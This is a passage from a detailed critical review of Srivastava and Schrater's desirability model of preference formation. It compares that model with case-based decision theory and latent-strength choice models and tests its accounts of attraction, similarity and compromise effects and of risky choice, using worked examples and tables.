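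Srivastava and Schrater expect departures from rational choice where markets expose people to goods unevenly, for example when people on low incomes don't come across luxury goods. The four-option record suggests that the other goods on offer matter as much as how often a person encounters a good. If two shoppers have the same ranking and have seen a mid-priced wine equally often, the one who usually saw it beside better wines will give it a much lower score than the one who usually saw it beside worse wines.

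The claim about laboratories is closer to the truth. If an experimenter offers every pair of items equally often, the items are interchangeable within the experiment, and the score will match a stable ranking. But an experiment can easily show every item equally often without offering every pair equally often. If it repeatedly asks participants to choose between a and b, and between c and d, all four items get the same exposure, but b scores 0 and c scores 1.

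Participants also bring a lifetime of earlier choices, and the score depends on the whole history. Srivastava and Schrater rely on this when they argue that choices between sums of money usually satisfy context consistency and transitivity because people have long experience of picking the larger number. But that experience would also have to meet the exposure condition, and people haven't seen all sums of money equally often or against the same alternatives. One could reply that participants remember the laboratory as a separate context, so their outside experience gets little weight. Then their long practice with money would also get little weight, and it couldn't explain why their choices in the experiment are so orderly.

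## Two other ways to turn choice records into values

A dish's win frequency doesn't record how good the dish was each time or which other dishes it was chosen over. Case-based decision theory uses the first kind of information, scoring an option by how well it turned out in similar situations. Latent-strength models use the second, giving each option a strength that would explain which options beat which. Srivastava and Schrater present their model as a generalization of case-based decision theory and say it meets most of that theory's axioms.

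### Adding up similar cases

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced case-based decision theory in 1995 for decisions where nobody can list everything that might happen. *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* gives the example of parents hiring a nanny. They can't assign a probability to every way a candidate might disappoint them, so they ask for references and give the most weight to those from families like their own.

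In the theory, a case consists of a problem q, the act a that someone chose, and the result r. Faced with a new problem p, the agent gives each act the score

U(a) = Σ s(p,q) u(r)

where the sum covers every remembered case in which someone chose a. The similarity s(p,q) is a number from 0 to 1, and u(r) is the utility of the result. Similarity also covers recall. If a voter would agree that the Korean War resembles a new conflict but doesn't think of it, its similarity is zero for him.

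The diner has ordered salmon eight times in cafés and once in a steakhouse, and steak once in a café and four times in steakhouses. Suppose she enjoyed every meal equally, with a utility of 1, and is in a steakhouse tonight. If café visits have a similarity of 0.2 to tonight and steakhouse visits a similarity of 1, salmon scores 0.2 × 8 + 1 = 2.6 and steak scores 0.2 + 4 = 4.2. If the café similarity is 0.5, salmon scores higher, 5 to 4.5, because she has ordered it so many times in cafés.

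The formula for these scores uses only the evenings when she ordered steak, while the desirability score also counts the evenings when she passed it over, as losses. To bring the two theories together, Srivastava and Schrater treat each option on an old menu as a separate case, with a result of 1 if it was acceptable and 0 if it wasn't.

Adding a constant to every utility can change the agent's choices here, unlike in most theories of choice. A result above zero makes the agent more likely to repeat an act, and a result below zero makes it less likely. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore interpret zero as an aspiration level, the point at which a result is good enough. An agent with no memories picks at random. If the result is below zero, it tries something else. It stops searching once it finds an act that always gives a result above zero, so it may never discover a better one.

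In the case-based approach, an untried act scores zero, so it ranks above every act that has disappointed the agent. An untried dish also gets a desirability score of zero if missing evidence counts as zero, but that is the lowest possible desirability score. After a bad salmon dish, the case-based diner has a reason to try something new, while a diner who only counts orders doesn't.

### Sum or average

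In an example from Gilboa and Schmeidler, an agent has chosen act a ten times, for a payoff of 1 each time, and act b twice, for a payoff of 4 each time. All the cases are equally similar to the present one. With an aspiration level of zero, a scores 10 and b scores 8, so the agent keeps choosing a although b's payoff is four times as large. With an aspiration level of 2, a scores −10 and b scores 4. The ranking switches at an aspiration level of 0.25, where both acts score 7.5.

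An average avoids this preference for familiar acts:

V(a) = Σ s(p,q) u(r) / Σ s(p,q)

In the example, V is 1 for a and 4 for b, no matter how often the agent has tried each. The desirability score is a similar average, but of wins and losses instead of utilities, weighted by p(x|c) p(c|o). Srivastava and Schrater compare their model only with the sum, although their formula is closer to the average.

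The average has its own weakness when an act has only one case. V then equals the utility of that case's result, however small the similarity, but drops to zero when the similarity reaches zero. The desirability score has the same jump. If the diner has seen a dish in only one context, its score is its win frequency there, even if she is almost certain that tonight's context is different.

Gilboa and Schmeidler treat the sum as their main rule. They show that if the aspiration level adjusts suitably to experience, an agent using the sum eventually makes the best choices in a recurring problem, while an agent using the average may not. They concede that the sum seems wrong for repeated problems if the aspiration level stays fixed.

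They also extend the theory to acts that nobody has tried. Someone considering an apartment can draw on her experience of renting a different one in the same neighbourhood, because the two acts are similar. In this version, the similarity function compares pairs of problem and act. The theory can therefore score a new dish based on similar dishes, which Srivastava and Schrater left for future work.

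A case can be hypothetical. Suppose a driver takes road A to the airport and learns on the way that road B was closed. She can store "I took road B and arrived late" as if it had happened. The diner could also store that she would have been happy with the steak she passed over, a fact her orders alone don't show.

### When evidence adds up

The formula for U assumes that evidence adds up across cases. Gilboa and Schmeidler show which rankings fit that assumption. They hold the present problem fixed and imagine that each remembered case could have occurred any number of times. The agent has a ranking of the options for every such memory. Only the number of occurrences matters, which they compare to de Finetti's exchangeability. They then state four axioms:

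- **Ranking.** For every memory, the agent's ranking is complete and transitive.
- **Combination.** If two separate memories each rank x at least as high as y, so does the memory that combines them. If either ranks x strictly higher, so does the combined memory.
- **Archimedean axiom.** If a memory ranks x strictly above y, then enough copies of it will outweigh any other memory.
- **Diversity.** For any four options, and any order of those four, some possible memory ranks them in that order.

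If the axioms hold, each option x and case c have a number w(x,c) that measures how much the case supports the option. The agent ranks options by adding up these numbers over the cases in its memory, counting a case each time it occurred. The first three axioms don't guarantee this on their own. Adding diversity does, but diversity is stronger than necessary, since some additive rankings violate it.

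Combination is the main assumption. Gilboa and Schmeidler defend it with the example of a patient who consults two physicians from different hospitals. The physicians have seen different patients but reason in the same way, and both recommend treatment a over treatment b. If the patient sees no need for them to pool their records, she is relying on combination.

The Archimedean axiom is easier to doubt. In *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory*, Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) imagine a voter who remembers a candidate's many good decisions and single conviction for embezzlement. The voter could reasonably refuse to support the candidate no matter how many more good decisions the candidate made, but the axiom rules this out.

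*Inductive Inference* (2003) uses the same approach to rank hypotheses instead of acts. The support that a case gives a hypothesis can then be the logarithm of the case's likelihood under that hypothesis. Bayesian updating multiplies the likelihoods of independent observations, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. If two sets of observations are each more likely under one hypothesis than under another, so are both sets together.

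An observer still can't tell from additive support what the agent values. Suppose someone keeps repeating an act after a certain result. She may have liked the result and think the new problem is similar. If the theory allows negative similarity, she could also have disliked the result and think the new problem is the opposite of the old one. Both explanations fit because her choices depend only on the product of similarity and utility. Gilboa and colleagues separate similarity from utility by asking how she would rank her options if the same past decisions had led to different results. They acknowledge that a single real sequence of choices usually contains too little information to do this.

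### Does the desirability score meet the axioms?

Srivastava and Schrater compare their model with the five axioms in the 2002 paper, which include the ranking, combination and Archimedean axioms in the same form. They say their model satisfies the combination axiom because of "the basic logic of evidence accumulation" in Cox's axioms, which describe how degrees of belief must relate to one another to be probabilities.

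Two memories can each favour x even though the combined memory favours y, as the Simpson's paradox record shows. An agent that remembers only one of its two contexts ranks x higher, whichever one it is, but an agent that remembers both and thinks they are equally likely ranks y higher, by 0.75 to 0.35.

Starting each option with one imagined win and one imagined loss doesn't help. The estimates are then 0.83 for x and 0.79 for y in the first context, 0.30 and 0.25 in the second, and 0.36 and 0.74 when the agent pools the two records.

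Removing the observation probability from the formula would put x ahead in this example, but the rule would still fail in others. If all 400 menus came from one context and the two sets of figures were from different years, the agent would pool them into a single win frequency, and y would again lead. The average rule V violates combination for the same reason. The sum U satisfies combination but, unlike V, ranks x and y differently in the two memories. If each win has a utility of 1 and each loss a utility of 0, y leads by 80 to 9 in the first context and x leads by 30 to 2 in the second.

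Cox's axioms don't imply combination either, because a Bayesian agent's prior can lead it to violate combination. Suppose the diner is deciding whether salmon or steak is the better dish at a new restaurant, and her prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of salmon. Two friends each give her independent evidence that is three times as likely if steak is better. After hearing from either friend alone, she would still favour salmon, at 4 to 3. After hearing from both, her odds are 4 to 9, and she switches to steak. She has reasoned correctly, and she switches because only the combined evidence is strong enough to overcome her prior.

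The four axioms do not allow a prior, because with no cases in memory every sum is zero and all the options tie. In *Simplicity and likelihood*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (2010) gave axioms under which each theory's score is its log-likelihood plus a fixed number, which they interpret as a measure of the theory's complexity. The fixed number could also be the logarithm of a prior probability.

Srivastava and Schrater also misread the ranking axiom. They equate it with their own conditions that preferences stay the same in every context and are transitive between contexts. The original axiom only requires a complete and transitive ranking for each memory, with the present problem held fixed. Any rule that gives every option a number satisfies it, including one that reverses its ranking when the menu changes. They also describe the diversity axiom as requiring that the agent's history contain all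 relevant comparisons, but that axiom concerns memories the agent could have had.

The misreading matters because they then claim that their model explains choices that case-based decision theory can't, such as the switch from salmon to steak when frog legs appear. Suppose the diner remembers ten meals in cheap restaurants, seven of salmon and three of steak, and ten in upscale restaurants, three of salmon and seven of steak. He enjoyed them all equally. If we use the 2012 menu likelihood as the similarity, the short menu has a similarity of 1 to cheap restaurants and 3/4 to upscale ones. Salmon scores 7 + 0.75 × 3 = 9.25 and steak scores 8.25. The long menu swaps the similarities, so steak scores 9.25 and salmon 8.25. Case-based decision theory can therefore produce the switch too.

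### Strengths behind the choices

Latent-strength models explain a choice by which option is stronger and how much noise affects the decision. In the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, each option i has a strength θ_i that nobody observes directly. The probability that the agent chooses i over j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

Options of equal strength each win half the time. An option stronger by 1 wins 73 percent of the time, and one stronger by 2 wins 88 percent. Only the differences in strength affect how often an option wins, so there is no aspiration level.

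*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) groups this with other random utility models, in which the agent picks the option with the highest utility after noise is added to each. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone assumed normally distributed noise. Luce's 1959 model corresponds to noise with a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed to one side. The difference between two independent Gumbel noise terms follows the curve in the Bradley–Terry formula.

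The two kinds of noise give similar predictions when the options are close in value, but not when one is much better. Suppose a diner chooses lobster over salmon 95 percent of the time, and salmon over chicken 95 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that she will choose chicken over lobster about once in 362 occasions, whereas Thurstone's model predicts about once in 2,000.

To estimate the strengths, a researcher usually picks the values that make the recorded choices most probable. This doesn't work for the four-option record, where an agent with the ranking a, b, c, d never made a mistake. Widening every gap in strength always makes the choices more probable, so the best estimates are infinite.

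A Bayesian version avoids this by giving each strength a normal prior with mean 0 and variance v. The most probable strengths are then the ones that maximize

−Σ log(1 + e^(−(θ_winner − θ_loser))) − Σ θ_i² / (2v)

The first sum covers the eight choices and the second covers the four options. A small v means the researcher expects the options to be nearly equal. The table gives the estimates for different values of v.

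| Prior variance | a | b | c | d | Chance of choosing b over c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.17 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.18 | 0.18 | −0.90 | 41% |
| 2.99 | 1.61 | 0 | 0 | −1.61 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.72 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −2.72 | 69% |
| 100 | 5.33 | 1.32 | −1.32 | −5.33 | 93% |

With a variance above about 3, the model correctly ranks b over c. With a smaller variance, it makes the same mistake as the win frequency.

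This happens because a win pulls an option's estimated strength up in proportion to the probability that it would have lost, and a loss pulls it down in proportion to the probability that it would have won. If the prior keeps all the strengths close to zero, each option has about an even chance in every contest, so all wins and losses count about equally. The estimates are then roughly proportional to wins minus losses, which are 4 for a, −2 for b, 2 for c and −4 for d. Since all four options appeared equally often, this gives the same order as the win frequencies.

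With a looser prior, a can move so far ahead that b's losses to it are only weak evidence about b. At the point where b and c tie, both have a strength of zero. The win over c pulls b up by 1/2, so the three losses to a must pull it down by 1/2 in total, or 1/6 each. For that, b must have a 1/6 chance of beating a, so a's strength must be log 5, or 1.61. It reaches that strength only when the prior's variance is about 2.99.

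That prior is fairly wide. Its standard deviation is about 1.73, and when the strengths of two options differ by that much, the agent chooses the stronger one about 85 percent of the time. The model needs such a wide prior only because the record is short. Repeating the whole record n times has the same effect on the most probable strengths as multiplying the prior variance by n. Three copies are just enough to put b ahead with a variance of 1, and thirty are enough with a variance of 0.1. Extra copies don't help the win frequency method, because they leave each option's win frequency unchanged.

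### What a single strength leaves out

But these models assume that each option has one strength, whatever else is on the menu. In Luce's version for larger menus, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^θ. The odds of salmon against steak are then the same on every menu that offers both, so adding frog legs can't reverse them. A researcher could give each option a separate strength in each context, but would then have to work out which context applied to each choice, as in the desirability model.

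The assumption can also fail within one context. According to Benavoli, this may be because people can't tell apart options of nearly equal utility, or because someone has several conflicting utilities at once. Some machine-learning methods learn directly which of any two options the agent prefers, without using strengths. They can represent circular preferences, but they need a lot of data to learn that an agent's preferences are transitive.

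Strengths can also depend on an option's attributes. In one of Benavoli's examples, a model uses comparisons between foods to learn how much someone likes particular ingredients and cooking methods, and uses this to suggest similar dishes. It can therefore score a dish that has never appeared on a menu, as long as the dish has familiar attributes.

### When the noise is lopsided

Assuming a form for the noise is riskier than it looks, because a choice record alone may not be enough to check it. Suppose a diner's taste varies from night to night. On 60 percent of evenings she prefers salmon to steak by 1 unit of utility, and on the other 40 percent she prefers steak by 4. She orders salmon 60 percent of the time, so a Bradley–Terry model would give salmon the higher strength. But steak is better for her on average, by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 unit.

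Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer (2021) study this problem in *Time Will Tell*. If the noise is symmetric, meaning it is equally likely to favour either option by any given amount, the option the agent chooses more often has the higher average utility. Without symmetry or some similar restriction, we can't tell from choice frequencies which option has the higher average utility.

They show that response times can replace the assumption of symmetry. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Suppose an observer knows only that a larger difference in utility leads to a faster choice, and records how long each choice takes. For any deadline, the observer can count how often the diner had chosen salmon by then and how often steak. If salmon is ahead at every deadline, then utility differences of any given size or larger favour salmon at least as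 often as they favour steak. Salmon's average utility must therefore be at least as high as steak's.

In the example, suppose the diner takes 1 second to choose when one dish is better by 4, and 4 seconds when it is better by 1. After 2 seconds she has chosen steak on 40 percent of evenings and salmon on none. After 5 seconds salmon is ahead by 60 to 40. Neither dish leads at every deadline, so the test gives no answer, which is better than the wrong answer we got from the frequencies. If salmon were instead better by 4 on 60 percent of evenings and steak better by 1 on the rest, salmon would lead at every deadline and the test would correctly favour it.

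The method needs more data than most choice records contain, and the decision times have to reflect how difficult each choice was. A diner who takes a minute to order because they are talking to the waiter isn't necessarily torn between two dishes.

The desirability score is meant to estimate how often each dish is the one to choose, and salmon was the one to choose on 60 percent of evenings. Lopsided noise becomes an error only when someone reads the score as a measure of how much good each dish does her. The acceptability version has the same limit, because it gives a 1 to both a barely acceptable dish and a wonderful one.

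### Comparing the methods

The values learned from the four-option record depend heavily on what the agent keeps track of. Suppose options a, b, c and d give utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the agent remembers the result of each choice. The case-based average is then 4 for a, 3 for b, 2 for c and zero for d, which the agent never chose. This is the right order. The sum is 16 for a, 3 for b and 6 for c, so it ranks c above b, as the win frequency does. Raising the aspiration level to 1.75 changes the sums to 9, 1.25, 0.75 and 0, which are in the right order. Raising it to 2.5 makes the sum for c negative, so c ranks below the untried d.

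| Method | What it stores | What it assumes | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability score | Appearances and wins in each context | Options faced similar rivals | Favours an option that met weak rivals |
| Case-based sum | The problem, choice and result of each case | Results have utilities with a meaningful zero | Favours an option chosen often |
| Case-based average | The same cases | Results have utilities | Relies too much on a single, barely relevant case |
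| Latent strengths | Which option beat which | One strength per option and a known form of noise | Misses reversals caused by the menu |

The case-based average does well here because, unlike the other methods, it uses information about how good each result was. Srivastava and Schrater would object that a theory of preference should explain how the agent knows this rather than assume it. Estimating latent strengths doesn't require knowing this, but it does require a record of the rivals. The desirability model could also keep a small table for each context of which options beat which, and estimate strengths from it. This would correct for weak rivals and still allow the ranking to change with the menu. But the diner has only five steakhouse visits to learn from, so the prior would determine much of the result.

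## How well the model reproduces known findings

Srivastava and Schrater support their model mainly by showing that it can produce context effects that psychologists had already reported. In each demonstration, they assume that the chooser remembers certain results from menus of two options, average those results with the formula for R(x), and compare the scores on a menu of three. An option's observation probability is 1 in every context that contains it, so the scores depend only on win frequencies and the weight of each context.

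### A decoy beside the salmon

Suppose a diner likes salmon and steak equally, and the restaurant adds a smaller portion of the same salmon at the same price. The attraction effect is that this decoy makes people more likely to order the full portion of salmon. *The Limits of Attraction* (2016) warns that the effect may be less robust than its fame suggests, because most demonstrations use highly stylized options.

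In the model, salmon and steak have each been chosen half the time when offered together, and salmon has been chosen over the small portion nine times out of ten. The three-dish menu has one mismatch with each of these two-dish contexts, so the 2012 penalty weights them equally. Salmon scores (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7. Steak has appeared in only one of the contexts, so its score stays at 0.5. Srivastava's dissertation uses eight times out of ten instead of nine, which gives salmon a score of 0.8 − 0.3p, where p is the weight of the salmon–steak context. Salmon therefore scores higher than steak for any p below 1.

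Salmon's lead shrinks once the diner has also chosen between steak and the small portion. If the diner picked steak seven times out of ten, steak scores 0.6, and if nine times, it ties with salmon at 0.7. So the model produces the effect because salmon has been compared with a weak option and steak hasn't. The score made c look better than b in the four-option record for the same reason. People may well make this mistake, but it is harder to accept as the rational inference that Srivastava and Schrater take it to be.

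It is also unclear when the diner acquired her record of salmon beating the decoy. If she had it before tonight, she wouldn't have been indifferent between salmon and steak. Even on a menu of just those two dishes, the 2012 penalty would give the salmon–decoy context a quarter of the weight, and salmon would lead by 0.6 to 0.5. If she has never seen the decoy before, she has no such record, and the two dishes stay tied. Srivastava and Schrater write as though she makes the comparison when the decoy appears. She would then have to notice that less fish for the same money is a bad deal, but the model doesn't represent portion sizes or prices, so the modeller has to supply the result.

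An experiment by Egan and colleagues, which they also cite, avoids this problem because the choice history was part of the experiment. The researchers found three colours of sticker that children liked equally, and three colours of M&M's that capuchin monkeys liked equally. After choosing green over red, for example, the participants tended to choose blue over red. In the model, if each colour had previously won five of ten contests with each of the others, one more loss to green would lower red's score against blue from 0.5 to about 0.489, and an agent that picks the option with the highest score would choose blue. Egan and colleagues' own explanation, cognitive dissonance, predicts the same choice, because it holds that a chooser thinks less of something after turning it down.

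### A near-copy with no record

In the similarity effect, adding an option makes people less likely to choose the existing option it resembles. Suppose the diner has chosen salmon over steak six times out of ten. If the restaurant adds trout, which she finds very similar to salmon, she now prefers steak.

In their summary of the background assumptions, Srivastava and Schrater list salmon and trout as equally preferred. Salmon then scores (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55, still ahead of steak's 0.4. In their written explanation, however, the diner has no history with trout, so the salmon–trout context adds occasions when salmon was available but none when it was acceptable. This in effect counts the missing comparison as a failure and lowers salmon's score to 0.3, but steak has no history with trout either.

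| Treatment of missing comparisons with trout | Salmon | Steak |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Count salmon's as a tie, leave out steak's | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Count salmon's as a failure, leave out steak's | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Count both as failures | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Only the third treatment reverses the preference, and nothing in the formula justifies treating the two dishes differently.

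Srivastava's dissertation derives the reversal differently, by pooling the records of salmon and trout. This gives a score of 0.5 − 0.2p, which is below 0.4 when p, the weight of the salmon–steak context, is more than half. However, his denominator counts trout as available on the salmon–steak menus, where it wasn't. Correcting this gives a pooled score of (10 − 4p)/(20 − 10p), which is never below 0.5, so salmon stays ahead.

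In 2012 Srivastava and Schrater described the effect as dividing probability among similar options. This makes sense for shares of orders. If 60 percent of diners want fish and split evenly between salmon and trout, steak becomes the most popular dish with 40 percent. A desirability score isn't a share, though, and adding trout to the menu gives the diner no reason to think less of salmon.

Srivastava predicts that the effect will disappear when the original preference is strong and return as more near-copies are added to the menu. If each missing comparison counts as a failure for salmon alone, nine near-copies would overturn a preference of 0.9 to 0.1. In 2015 he and Schrater extended the explanation to choice overload, the finding that people are less likely to pick something from a large selection. They predicted that people who strongly prefer some of the items would not be affected,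 which is hard to reconcile with nine near-copies overturning a strong preference.

### The wine in the middle

Simonson and Tversky proposed that an option becomes more attractive when it falls between the other options and less attractive when it is extreme. Under this compromise effect, a diner who prefers a cheap wine to a mid-priced one will choose the mid-priced one when an expensive wine is added.

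The assumptions that Srivastava and Schrater (2015) list for the compromise effect rule out a preference for the mid-priced wine. The cheap wine beats the mid-priced one in one context, and the expensive wine beats it in the other. If each wins by 0.7 to 0.3, the mid-priced wine scores 0.3 and the other two score 0.7. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the mid-priced wine's score is always an average of two numbers below one half, while the other two wines score above one half.

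The 2012 paper gives the opposite account, in which the mid-priced wine gains from favourable comparisons with the newcomer and the cheap wine loses from unfavourable ones. This works if, for example, the cheap wine beats the mid-priced one by 0.6 to 0.4, the mid-priced wine beats the expensive one by 0.7 to 0.3, and the expensive wine beats the cheap one by 0.7 to 0.3. The scores are then 0.45 for the cheap wine, 0.55 for the mid-priced one and 0.5 for the expensive one. But these preferences are circular, so the explanation assumes a diner who is already inconsistent. A milder version is possible without circular preferences, as long as the mid-priced wine does better than the cheap one against the expensive wine by enough to make up for losing directly to the cheap one.

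Srivastava's dissertation uses a third set of assumptions. It gives each pair two records, one for each way of judging the options, such as by price and by quality. The cheap wine beats the mid-priced one seven times out of ten by price, but loses eight times out of ten by quality. Overall, the cheap and mid-priced wines each win half their contests with the expensive one. With equal weights, the mid-priced wine scores 0.525 and the cheap one 0.475.

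The mid-priced wine leads only because it had already won eleven of its twenty contests with the cheap one. The contests with the expensive wine halve that lead, from 0.10 to 0.05. The expensive wine helps the mid-priced one only by reminding the diner of the quality record. Srivastava recognizes that the wines would tie if the two records mirrored each other. He therefore predicts a compromise effect only when the middle option wins more clearly on the new standard than it loses on the old one, which an experimenter could check.

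### How much the assumptions contribute

The model needs the fewest added assumptions to reproduce a finding about electric shocks. Vlaev and colleagues found that people paid much more to avoid a medium shock when it was mixed with low shocks than with high ones. Srivastava models this with the pointer that marks the worst option. A medium shock is always the worst option when the alternative is low, so its undesirability is 1. After experience with high shocks, its undesirability falls to the weight of the low–medium context.

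The model predicts the right direction, and the experimenters supplied much of the relevant experience. But the model only counts which shock was worst, so it can't represent how much worse it was. In the model, someone who had experienced medium shocks only alongside high ones would give the medium shocks an undesirability of zero. People's offers also depended on how much money the experimenters had given them, which the score doesn't take into account.

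Srivastava and Schrater write that differences in the background assumptions "actually make the effects hold", and call the theory a "formal container" for accumulating evidence. The same formula could produce the opposite of the attraction effect. If the small portion had beaten the full portion nine times out of ten, salmon would score 0.3 and steak 0.5. That record would be odd because of what we know about food and prices, not because of anything in the model. The fits would be stronger evidence for the model if the researchers had measured the history first and then predicted the choice.

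### Gambles as contests between outcomes

Srivastava extends the model to gambles by treating each pair of possible outcomes as a context. In each context the gamble with the larger sum wins, and equal sums count as half a win each. Suppose one gamble pays $20 with a 10 percent chance and the other pays $50 with a 5 percent chance. The first pays more 9.5 percent of the time, the second pays more 5 percent of the time, and they tie at zero otherwise. The scores are 0.5225 and 0.4775, so the agent takes the first gamble, although it is worth $2 on average and the second is worth $2.50. The agent would make the same choice if the second gamble paid $50 million instead of $50, because the scores depend only on which sum is larger.

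This insensitivity also explains a result that Srivastava presents as a success. He simulated agents choosing between a chance of winning 200 and a larger chance of winning 40, then fitted a utility curve to their choices. The curve's risk aversion was 0.67 (where 0 means that twice the money is worth twice as much), which is within the range that experimenters find in people. With other payoffs, the estimate ranged from 0.2 when the larger payoff was twice the smaller to 0.9 when it was 200 times the smaller.

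Let P be the probability of winning the larger payoff and Q the probability of winning the smaller one. The scores are equal when P = Q(1 − P), which gives Q/P = 1 + Q. An expected-utility agent would be indifferent there only if it valued the larger payoff at 1 + Q times the smaller one. So the larger payoff always counts for between one and two times as much, whatever the amounts. A fixed ratio of about 1.7 reproduces all of Srivastava's estimates. It also implies negative risk aversion when the larger payoff is less than about 1.7 times the smaller one. Srivastava reports negative estimates for payoff ratios below 1.5 and attributes them to the fitting procedure, but an agent that ignores payoff size would produce them.

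The model fails on the Allais paradox, as he and Schrater both acknowledge. The paradox concerns two pairs of gambles.

| | Gamble A | Gamble B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | $1,000 for certain | 89% chance of $1,000, 10% of $5,000, 1% of nothing | 0.455 | 0.545 |
| Second pair | 11% chance of $1,000 | 10% chance of $5,000 | 0.4995 | 0.5005 |

People tend to choose A from the first pair and B from the second. Expected utility can't produce this pattern, because the second pair is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1,000 removed from both gambles. The desirability model chooses B both times. In the first pair, A pays more than B only in the 1 percent of cases where B pays nothing, so the agent would choose A only if it treated that 1 percent chance as more than 10 percent. Srivastava notes that people overestimate small risks, but finds it unsatisfactory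 to add this distortion by hand.

In 2015 Srivastava and Schrater stated this limitation more generally. Their agent reasons with accurate probabilities, so the model can't explain choices that depend on distorted probabilities, including the patterns of risk taking that prospect theory describes. It also can't explain how preferences change when a reward is delayed.

### Putting a size on money

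In *Magnitude-sensitive preference formation* (2014), Srivastava, Vul and Schrater observed that the original model couldn't distinguish a 10 percent chance of $20 from a 10 percent chance of $20,000 when the alternative was a safe $1. In their revised version, people know that more money is better, and the desirability of a sum is the share of remembered sums that it exceeds.

For example, suppose someone remembers mostly small sums, so that m dollars exceeds a fraction m/(m + 10) of the sums in memory. Then $10 has a desirability of 0.5, $20 has 0.67 and $30 has 0.75. Each extra $10 adds less, as with an ordinary utility curve. An even chance of $20 or nothing has an expected desirability of 0.33, the same as a sure $5, so this person would be indifferent between those two but would prefer a sure $10 to the gamble.

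The curve flattens in this way wherever larger sums are rarer than smaller ones. Srivastava and colleagues assume a Pareto distribution, in which sums become steadily rarer as they get larger. In his dissertation, Srivastava had described not needing such an assumption as an advantage of his method over Decision by Sampling, an earlier theory that also values sums by comparing them with others from memory.

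The paper also claims that relative risk aversion rises with wealth because richer people have seen larger sums. But if wealth only raises the largest sum someone remembers, it multiplies the rest of the curve by a constant, so a richer and a poorer person would make the same choices between gambles whose payoffs they had both seen before. If large sums are also more common in a rich person's memory, risk aversion falls. Replacing the 10 in the formula with 1,000 makes the curve almost straight between $0 and $20.

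The model explains what people will pay by multiplying how often they come across a sum of money by how often they have seen the item at that price. In the model, ordinary demand falls as prices rise because larger sums are rarer. Luxuries known as Veblen goods sell worse when they become cheaper because buyers aren't used to the low price. For Giffen goods, which sell better when their prices rise because a substitute becomes too expensive, the paper assumes that buyers have seen a wider range of prices. It attributes anchoring to the large influence that early examples have until experience outweighs them.

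These examples are illustrations rather than fits to sales data, and each needs its own assumption about which prices are familiar. The authors predict that people will hesitate to buy a MacBook for $100. By the same reasoning, a half-price sale could put people off an ordinary phone, unless their greater familiarity with small sums outweighed the strangeness of the price.

### The fit to risky choices

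The most quantitative test covers 35 choices between a gamble and a safe sum, each made by 70 to 100 people. The gambles combined seven probabilities of winning, from 0.01 to 0.67, with five levels of expected value. Srivastava and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents and compared the share of agents that chose the gamble with the share of people who did. They report that the predictions fell within one standard deviation of the data in 34 of the 35 cases.

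That success required several additions to the model. The researchers fitted the parameters of the Pareto curve and the rate of random choice to the data, and the rate came out at 25 percent. They also distorted the probabilities, an effect the desirability model can't explain, using a curve and parameter values from earlier research. The Pareto curve itself works like a classical utility function, as they acknowledge, so a conventional model with a similar curve, the same distortion and the same randomness should fit about as well. The result is therefore weak evidence that people choose without using utilities.

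The agreement may also be too good. The original data did not include standard deviations, so the researchers estimated them from a binomial distribution. With 85 people, the sampling error of a choice share near one half is about five percentage points. Even a model that predicted the true shares exactly would be within one sampling error of the data in only about 24 of 35 cases, and would reach 34 less than once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers' standard deviation was probably larger than the sampling error, which would have made the test easier to pass.

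NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published the reviews and the authors' reply. One reviewer called it a great paper for giving an intuitive idea a formal basis. Another asked what it added to Decision by Sampling and doubted that sums become steadily rarer as they get larger, since a car buyer sees $10 less often than $15,000. The authors replied that Decision by Sampling doesn't learn about contexts, and that they had chosen their distribution of sums for convenience and would allow one with a peak. But below such a peak, each extra dollar adds more desirability than the last, so the car buyer would seek risk when choosing between sums in that range.

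The same reviewer asked whether common round numbers should cause odd jumps in value. The authors said they should, and cited evidence of such effects in stock prices and consumer behaviour. When a third reviewer asked about loss aversion, the authors conceded the model could explain only part of it. If people recall only some past transactions, buyers may forget the highest acceptable prices and sellers may forget the lowest, so sellers ask for more than buyers offer.

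### Menus as news about the market

Srivastava and Schrater contrast their model with theories in which each option has a stable value and a menu helps the chooser discover it. Ahmad and Yu (2015), in *A Rational Model for Individual Differences in Preference Choice*, offer a related account that has stable values but doesn't need a record of earlier wins. Each option has two attributes, and its value is

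v = x^γ y^(1 − γ)

where x and y are its ratings on the attributes and γ is the relative importance of the first. The chooser doesn't know γ, but can learn about it from what is for sale.

Suppose a buyer is comparing a car rated 60 for safety and 40 for economy with one rated 40 for safety and 60 for economy. If the attributes matter equally, both cars are worth about 49. A third car, the decoy, is rated 50 for safety and 30 for economy, which is worse than the safer car on both counts. If the buyer expects cars on the market to be worth roughly 50, the decoy fits that expectation better if safety matters more than economy. With γ at 0.6, the safer car is worth 51 and the economical one 47, so the decoy makes the safer car look better.

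A car rated 80 and 20 has a similar influence and produces the compromise effect. The similarity effect has a different cause. A car rated 65 and 35 is so similar to the safer car that the two tend to be both better or both worse than the economical car. When they are better, they split the buyers, and when they are worse, the economical car gets all the buyers.

Ahmad and Yu simulated all three effects with the same parameters, changing only the third car's ratings. This is a more demanding test than supplying a new set of past preferences for each effect, although they too knew the effects in advance. They acknowledge that some findings contradict their model. Some studies have found a weaker attraction effect in inexperienced consumers, whereas the model predicts a stronger one because newcomers to a market have the most to learn from a decoy. People also shift towards an option when they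 see a slightly better version that turns out to be unavailable, but the model predicts that they will shift away from the original option.

An earlier version of Ahmad and Yu's model implied that everyone with enough experience would end up with the same preferences. The new version avoids this by including a personal trade-off. People can learn what the market values by looking, but they discover their own trade-off only by consuming what they choose.

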